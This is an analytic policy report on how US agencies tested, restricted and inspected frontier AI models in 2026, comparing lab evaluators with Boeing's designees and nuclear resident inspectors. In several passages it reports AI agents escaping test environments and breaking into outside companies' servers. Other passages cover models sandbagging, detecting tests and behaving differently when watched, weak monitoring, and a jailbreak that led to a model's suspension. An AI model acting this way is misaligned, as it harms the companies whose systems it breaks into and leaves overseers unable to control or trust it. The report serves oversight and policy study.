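| Treasury | Ended all use within a week | Secretary Scott Bessent joined the April 17 meeting |
| NASA | Ended at least some use | Reportedly began using Mythos in April |
| Energy | Its nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders | Wanted Mythos to help protect the power grid, according to one official |
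| Commerce | Several offices removed Claude | Restricted Anthropic's newest models on June 12 and released them on June 30 |

OMB's position was unclear. Its chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told departments that OMB was setting up protections that would let them begin using Mythos, according to *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. After the story appeared, an official said OMB was "not giving access to anything to agencies," according to Nextgov's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Barbaccia was discussing safeguards for a possible modified version of Mythos.

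The agencies disagreed partly because they had different jobs. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said every agency except the Department of War wanted Anthropic's products. That is probably an exaggeration, but the division makes sense, because Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance matter a great deal to the military and hardly at all to officials worried about an attack on the power grid. Another official accused Anthropic of using fear of Mythos to win "friendly ears in the government," and conceded that it was working.

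The NSA's use of Mythos was the most awkward for the Pentagon, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a danger to military systems. Axios reported the NSA's use of the model based on two unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor Anthropic confirmed it at the time. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) later also reported that the agency was using it.

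These dealings also hurt the Pentagon in court. Lin noted in August that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She treated the talks as one sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The appeals court still upheld a separate designation.

### From 90 days to 30

Mythos also changed the White House's general policy on AI, which had been to leave developers alone. In May, officials drafted an executive order to give the government an early look at models with advanced hacking abilities. Axios described a draft under which labs would voluntarily share these models at least 90 days before public release, while SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, gave the period as up to 90 days. It was not clear which agencies would run the scheme.

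Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back order privately on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio (2026) points out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. The main change shortened a 90-day period to 30 days.

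That was a large concession to the labs. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. A LessWrong forum post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, says that 90 days is longer than a product cycle, so a lab that waited could have its next model ready before it released the last one. But testers lose two thirds of their time, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that reviewers may not have long enough to identify the risks.

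### What the order asks of a lab

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting several other officials, whether a model passes the threshold to become a "covered frontier model." Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the category.

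A lab can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," which the lab and the government choose together. These could include banks, utilities, and other companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find their own weaknesses. The order sets no date for public release, which may come well after the partners get the model. It also says that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing.

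The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers keep control over when they release their models. This is a fair reading of the order, but other laws still give agencies ways to stop a release, and Commerce used one ten days later.

### Who does the testing

The Commerce Department already had a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for cyber and biological risks. CAISI had inherited agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. On May 5 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). All the agreements are voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that those with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require CAISI to publish its findings.

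The June order put Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) in charge of the work, and they need only consult Commerce. The order does not mention CAISI. Later that month, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the instruction, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the models and how much the public should learn.

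The NSA can help assess models because it knows what foreign hackers can do, and its staff have the clearances to compare a model with secret methods. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a use for the abilities it is supposed to assess. It might prefer to limit a model that finds unknown flaws to a few partners, because after a wide release companies would repair flaws the NSA wanted to exploit. It also answers to Hegseth, who was in litigation with one of the labs. CAISI has neither conflict, but it needs the labs' goodwill because it can't make them cooperate.

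### Commerce withdraws a model the government had tested

In early June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. It also released Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, but only to vetted groups. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

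At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon researchers had reported one and NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that officials had given it no written evidence. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also criticized the decision for not resting on any formal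 testing process or agreed threshold.

The NSA lost its access to Mythos 5 as a result. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Nothing public shows that Commerce was trying to win back its role in testing, and the NSA's own reviewers seem to have contributed to the decision. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and wanted the model to return "as soon as possible."

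On June 26, the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, 18 days after his department had imposed them. CAISI therefore helped settle the most important case that month, even though the June order had left it out.

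Anthropic also proposed to give the government earlier access to future models and lend technical staff to its evaluators, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce got further with Anthropic in 18 days than the Pentagon had in several months. Commerce's penalty hit the company's commercial business at once, whereas Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon's contract. Commerce's demand was also easier to meet, because Anthropic could strengthen a filter without abandoning a principle it had defended in public.

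OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it limited the models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses these events as its main evidence and calls the scheme voluntary "in name only." The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, believes OpenAI was cautious because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI did not give that reason, but the timing makes it plausible. The company said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

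### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on August 4 White House staff briefed a larger group of companies. The June order classifies only the benchmarks and the threshold, but according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to resemble existing evaluations.

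The framework was still unpublished on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a lab that joins may still share a model with foreign governments. If not, Britain's institute, which helped test Fable 5, could lose early access. The White House also has not announced which labs take part, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has delayed any release. The two best-documented interventions, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, came before the framework was finished.

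Some of this secrecy is sensible. A lab could train its model to score just below a published threshold, and attackers might learn something from a detailed hacking benchmark. But neither reason explains why the government must hide who qualifies as a trusted partner and what a lab can do if it disagrees with a decision.

Smaller labs have complained that they are being left out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objects to the hidden criteria, so the criticism does not come only from Trump's political opponents. Laffont and Tirole's work suggests that secrecy also makes regulatory capture easier, and the three labs that commented on the draft had a chance to shape rules their competitors could not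 see.

### What divided authority does to control

Division among agencies helped Anthropic as a seller. A lab that loses one government customer can look for another with different priorities, and each new customer makes the original ban harder to justify. The Pentagon wanted to show other labs that refusing its terms would hurt them, but this became less convincing when officials elsewhere began asking for Mythos.

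A lab needs only one willing agency to sell to the government, but any agency with the legal power to block a model's release can do so alone. Anthropic's allies at the NSA and the White House did not prevent Commerce from acting on June 12. A lab with many contacts in Washington may therefore get a contract easily and still be unsure whether it can release a model.

This uncertainty can make labs less willing to cooperate. For example, a lab might expect a launch to earn $40 million, and one agency might offer to clear it in return for $30 million of extra safeguards. If there is a 10 percent chance that the agency will change its mind and wipe out the earnings, the launch is worth $36 million (0.9 × $40 million), and the lab should accept. If four agencies each have an independent 10 percent chance of doing this, the launch is worth only about $26 million (0.9⁴ × $40 million), and the lab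 should turn the offer down, even if every agency is acting reasonably.

But a divided government is harder for one official to misuse. Hegseth could keep Claude out of military systems, but he could not make the Treasury share his view of the company. Several reviewers may also catch problems that one would miss, and a lab that has won over CAISI still has to satisfy the NSA. The Center for American Progress worries that a president who controlled every release could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other.

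Agencies are a weak check on the president, however. In February, nearly all of them dropped Claude within days of Trump's post, including some that soon wanted Anthropic back, and it took a court order to reopen the civilian market. The agencies differed openly over Mythos in April, but their disagreements protected Anthropic only once Trump's order was no longer in force and the White House wanted to talk to the company.

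Congress could reduce the uncertainty by naming a single agency to clear models and requiring the others to respect its decision unless new evidence appeared. A right of appeal to a court would keep any one official from having unlimited power. A single agency would be a more attractive target for capture, though, since a lab would need to win over only one set of officials. Anthropic has said it supports a power to block unsafe models if a statute makes the process transparent and fair, but no such statute exists. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory review through the June order, which cites no specific law that would authorize one.

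## Inspectors inside the company: Boeing, nuclear plants and AI laboratories

An agency that tests a model for 30 days before its release sees a nearly finished product, but not how the developer trained it, what the developer's staff have already used it for, or who has tried to steal the weights. To find that out, a government needs somebody inside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes Boeing's own employees to approve aircraft on its behalf. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, much as the weapons laboratories have federal site offices. AI labs have recently begun to admit outside evaluators, on terms the labs set.

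### Boeing: employees who sign for the government

A new airliner needs thousands of findings that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to make them all. Congress lets it delegate the work. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who dealt with the agency directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing chose the engineers, who then answered to Boeing managers. For each system on an aircraft, Boeing proposes how to prove compliance, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself. The authorized employees make the rest, and their approval counts as the FAA's. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

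Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, so delegation gives the decision to people with the relevant information. But an authorized employee serves two principals, the government and Boeing, and is paid only by Boeing.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had a strong reason to make MCAS look unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots.

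The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four authorized employees knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about that change. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

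The FAA made matters worse by delegating so much of the work. It eventually handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own engineers in a dispute over how well the design protected the rudder cables. The agency was so little involved that it could not have judged MCAS independently even if every Boeing employee had been candid.

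In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each authorized employee and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work. Boeing reorganized the unit. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had created found fewer opportunities for retaliation than before, but managers could still affect an authorized employee's salary and furlough ranking.

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet, but nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed the plug to allow a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. Investigators mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision, but also faulted the FAA for ineffective audits. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, admitted to Congress that the agency had been "too hands off" and had concentrated on paperwork.

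The FAA then put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. The cap directly affected Boeing's revenue, and the FAA could see at once whether Boeing was complying. In September 2025, the agency also began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for individual aircraft again, a power it had taken back after the crashes. Boeing could issue them only in alternate weeks, so that FAA officials would keep inspecting some of the aircraft. Boeing's wider authorization runs until 2028.

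Pressure on the authorized employees continued after the 2020 law. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than the company's revenue for half an hour, for violations around the time of the door plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards.

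### Nuclear plants: inspectors who work for the state

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the program after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It generally assigns at least two to each operating site, or more than 100 across the country. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the agency's budget, but the inspectors are NRC employees, and no owner can choose them or cut their pay. The NRC moves inspectors after at most seven years at a site so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch.

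Federal regulations require the plant to give resident inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access," equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have met the site's identification and safety requirements. Staff must not warn one another that an inspector is coming. A resident inspector typically visits the control room, attends planning meetings, watches tests and reads the reports that workers file about faults. Specialists from regional offices do the work that falls outside the resident inspector's expertise. The NRC carries out further inspections after serious findings and can order a reactor to shut down.

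Even so, resident inspectors missed one of the worst problems ever found at an American reactor. By March 2002, acid from leaking cooling water at Davis-Besse in Ohio had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. GAO found that inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid but had not understood what they meant, partly because the NRC had not trained them to. The owner, FirstEnergy, had also given the agency false information about its own inspections.

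Meanwhile, NRC staff were worried about cracks at plants of this type and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy asked to wait, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced the decision, but the agency's leaders disputed this conclusion. A resident inspector could not have corrected the agency's decision. FirstEnergy later paid more than $33 million in penalties.

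Security guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania slept on duty, and the NRC's on-site inspectors didn't notice. In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to the NRC about the sleeping guards. The agency asked the plant's owner, Exelon, to look into it, and Exelon found nothing. Six months later the NRC learned that a guard had filmed his colleagues asleep and taken the video to a television station.

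### METR at Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, is the nearest equivalent in AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its first study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started on those terms. The team has six evaluators, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

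METR's best-known criticism of Anthropic came five days later, from reviewers who had worked under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers had only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

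Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That is not very reassuring, because the models' abilities are growing quickly. The reviewers considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A government official who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

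The reviewers also lacked confidence that such an assessment would detect a higher risk if there were one. An earlier review, from March, helps explain why. In it, METR (2026) warned that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognize when it was being tested and behave better, and noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was somewhat reassured that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but no such evidence exists for a model that only Anthropic's staff have used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same concern about test awareness among its limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities will change suddenly as they grow.

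METR learned much more from a second project, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and measured how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and it interviewed researchers, though Anthropic could decline requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speedup. The public report put it at "not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

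Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. A companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason not to publish the evidence, but it would not justify withholding it from a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality.

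| | Boeing's authorized employees | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 1,500 during the MAX program | More than 100, usually at least two per site | Six |
| Employer | Boeing | The NRC | METR |
| Basis for access | Their jobs at Boeing | Federal regulations | Anthropic's consent |
| Power to stop the company | The FAA has it | The NRC has it | None |

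Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges is clearly right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. The complaint about independence is harder to judge. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points, but most auditors would not be allowed such close ties, and the NRC rotates its inspectors to prevent them. However, so few people can do this work that a strict rule against close ties might leave nobody to send.

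### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inspector depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR reported in late August. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the previous week. At least one of the dismissals involved METR.

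According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job and complained that he had received no further details. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

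OpenAI, however, said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It has not publicly explained what information they allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a researcher can break a real rule needed to protect a lab's secrets while telling an evaluator something it needs to know.

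The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong will probably tell METR only what a manager has approved. The main benefit of being on site is learning what isn't in the company's records, and METR would then learn less of it. The three researchers warned that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

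Since 1978, federal law has specifically protected nuclear workers who report safety problems, and those who lose their jobs for it can seek reinstatement through the Labor Department. Congress later gave similar protection to aviation workers. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks at AI developers. They may report a substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even if the company invited it in. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide, but it too covers only reports to officials, Congress or the employer. Either measure could be amended to cover reports to government-approved evaluators.

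### What an inspector would need to see

Training records matter most because they could show what the developer rewarded and whether staff had trained the model on something close to the tests it later passed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean that a model is safe or only that it has learned to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" labs is premature because nobody has agreed on how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, an inspector can compare the thickness of steel with a written limit. The lack of an agreed measure seems a better reason to give inspectors raw evidence than to wait until the methods are settled.

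Inspectors would also need records of how the lab uses its models internally, starting with the date most employees got access to each one. A model the lab never releases can still write code for its successor. The records should cover what the company's AI agents may change without a person's approval, and what they did when they met an obstacle. Security logs would show who had copied or tried to copy the models' weights, and whether the lab had fixed the weaknesses it found.

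Inspectors would have more material than they could read themselves. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems three times during tests that were supposed to be offline. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did, but missed a set that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. Automated filters selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious. A person who spent two minutes on each of those 9.2 million and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 150 years to read them. An inspector must therefore use AI too, preferably a model from another developer, since Claude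 might overlook the same things in its own records again.

A lab can also fail to notice that a safeguard is missing. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An inspector who asked only for the filters' alarm reports would have found nothing wrong.

The lab's monitors might also miss a model that deliberately does poor work without disclosing it, a danger that Anthropic's risk report calls "sandbagging." If a model does this in 100 projects and the lab's monitor flags 10, even an inspector who reads every alarm perfectly will learn of only 10. To find more, the inspector could ask staff whether the model's work had ever seemed oddly poor, and could give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and compare the results. These experiments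 would have to include unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try when it studied Anthropic's research.

### Who would do the inspecting

Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have a legal right to examine the books and can order changes. Even these powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had been too slow to make the bank fix them.

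AI companies have so far made voluntary promises. Anthropic signed a White House accord committing companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and besides METR it is using the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it, and the law that replaced it does not require them. The European Union's AI Act is stronger because it lets the European Commission demand access to the most capable models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and fine companies that refuse. Officials can use these powers when they have a reason to examine a model, whereas a resident inspector might find a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

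A US agency with the same powers would have trouble using them. It would need people who have trained large models, can design a test that a model does not recognize as a test, and know how a spy would steal weights. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, and frontier labs pay such people several times as much. The NRC can train a competent engineer to inspect reactors over a few years because reactors change slowly, but an AI inspector's knowledge would soon be out of date. The best recruits might be researchers on leave from the labs, but hiring them would bring back the conflicts of interest that Gyges objects to. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, so a government can attract such people if it offers interesting work and better pay than usual.

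A national project would need some of its inspectors to be government officials. A private evaluator without security clearances could not examine a model trained on secret intelligence, and every outside organization that holds a lab's data gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that in March this year attackers stole one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and that in May attackers probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

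The inspectors should not work for the agency that wants the model. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress broke it up, partly because critics thought it favored promotion over regulation, and gave the regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the Pentagon ran a national AI project and also employed its inspectors, an inspector who wanted to halt a training run would have to persuade officials who wanted the model.

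## The December 2026 cryptography findings: commercial release against state secrecy

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models separately, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before publishing a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so the government learned of one of the year's most sensitive AI results without an inspector. Neither company has named the affected algorithms or revealed its methods.

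Cryptography protects a message with a mathematical problem that is practically impossible to solve without a secret key. A weakness is a shortcut that makes the problem easier, although solving it may still take enormous computing power. Because these weaknesses are in the mathematics, an ordinary software patch cannot fix them. Users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the findings do not affect them. Both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

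### What the governments disclosed

The findings came out of private talks that began in the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

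On December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and called the discoveries part of a "significant threat." The same day, a joint statement from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible because a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and read them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet already matters for secrets that must last ten years.

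Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for moving the highest-priority systems.

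Outsiders soon began to guess what the governments were hiding. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove and concluded that the likely problem was 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many websites (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Nobody has confirmed this, but his method shows a limit of secrecy, since officials cannot tell defenders what to replace without hinting to attackers where to look.

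According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the price of bitcoin, which also relies on elliptic curves, plunged that week while cybersecurity stocks soared. After the joint statement on December 5, bitcoin rose about 3 percent, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Investors had several pieces of news to interpret, including a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which Anthropic had published on November 30 and independent cryptographers considered impractical.

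### Why the labs told the government

No general federal law requires an AI company to tell the government about a mathematical weakness it discovers. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report serious incidents and summarize some risk assessments, but the reports go to the state's emergency office. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China has a stricter rule, which since 2021 has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within two days, but the rule does not clearly cover a discovery about mathematics that everyone uses.

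The White House Accord, which six companies signed on September 29, didn't create a legal duty either. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, still cited the accord on December 5 when he called on the labs to act responsibly.

The labs had good reasons of their own to report the findings. They use the same encryption as everyone else, partly to protect their model weights, and could not replace it across the internet by themselves. Security researchers also commonly warn the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it. Staying silent would have been risky because a competitor might report the same weakness, as one did. The labs also knew that the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The government could not have punished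 a lab for hiding a finding it didn't know about, but it had many ways to put pressure on a lab that published without warning.

Disclosure therefore did the labs little harm, so the episode is weak evidence that they would volunteer damaging information. A lab that found a serious flaw in its flagship model days before a launch would face a much harder choice about whether to disclose it.

### What the state could have done about publication

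If the labs had wanted to publish the attack or sell it, the government would have had only partial legal means to stop them.

| Legal power | What it covers | Would it have covered the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Inventions in US patent applications | Only if a lab had applied for a patent |
| Classification rules | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Probably not, if the work was private |
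| Export controls | Technology sent abroad or shared with certain foreign nationals | Probably a private sale abroad, but generally not open publication |
| Defense Production Act | Information the government demands from industry | Possibly, but only if officials had known to ask |

The First Amendment makes it very hard to block publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The judge had relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even if a private citizen works them out. Congress has never passed a comparable law for cryptography.

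The government's informal power is greater than its formal power. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examines such models more closely than the public knows. A lab that wins a lawsuit over one paper may still need the NSA's goodwill for its next release.

### The NSA's earlier attempt to control cryptography

The NSA faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when universities and companies began doing serious work on cryptography. Its clearest success was with IBM. While designing a cipher for civilian use in 1974, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful method of attack, later called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered and published it around 1990.

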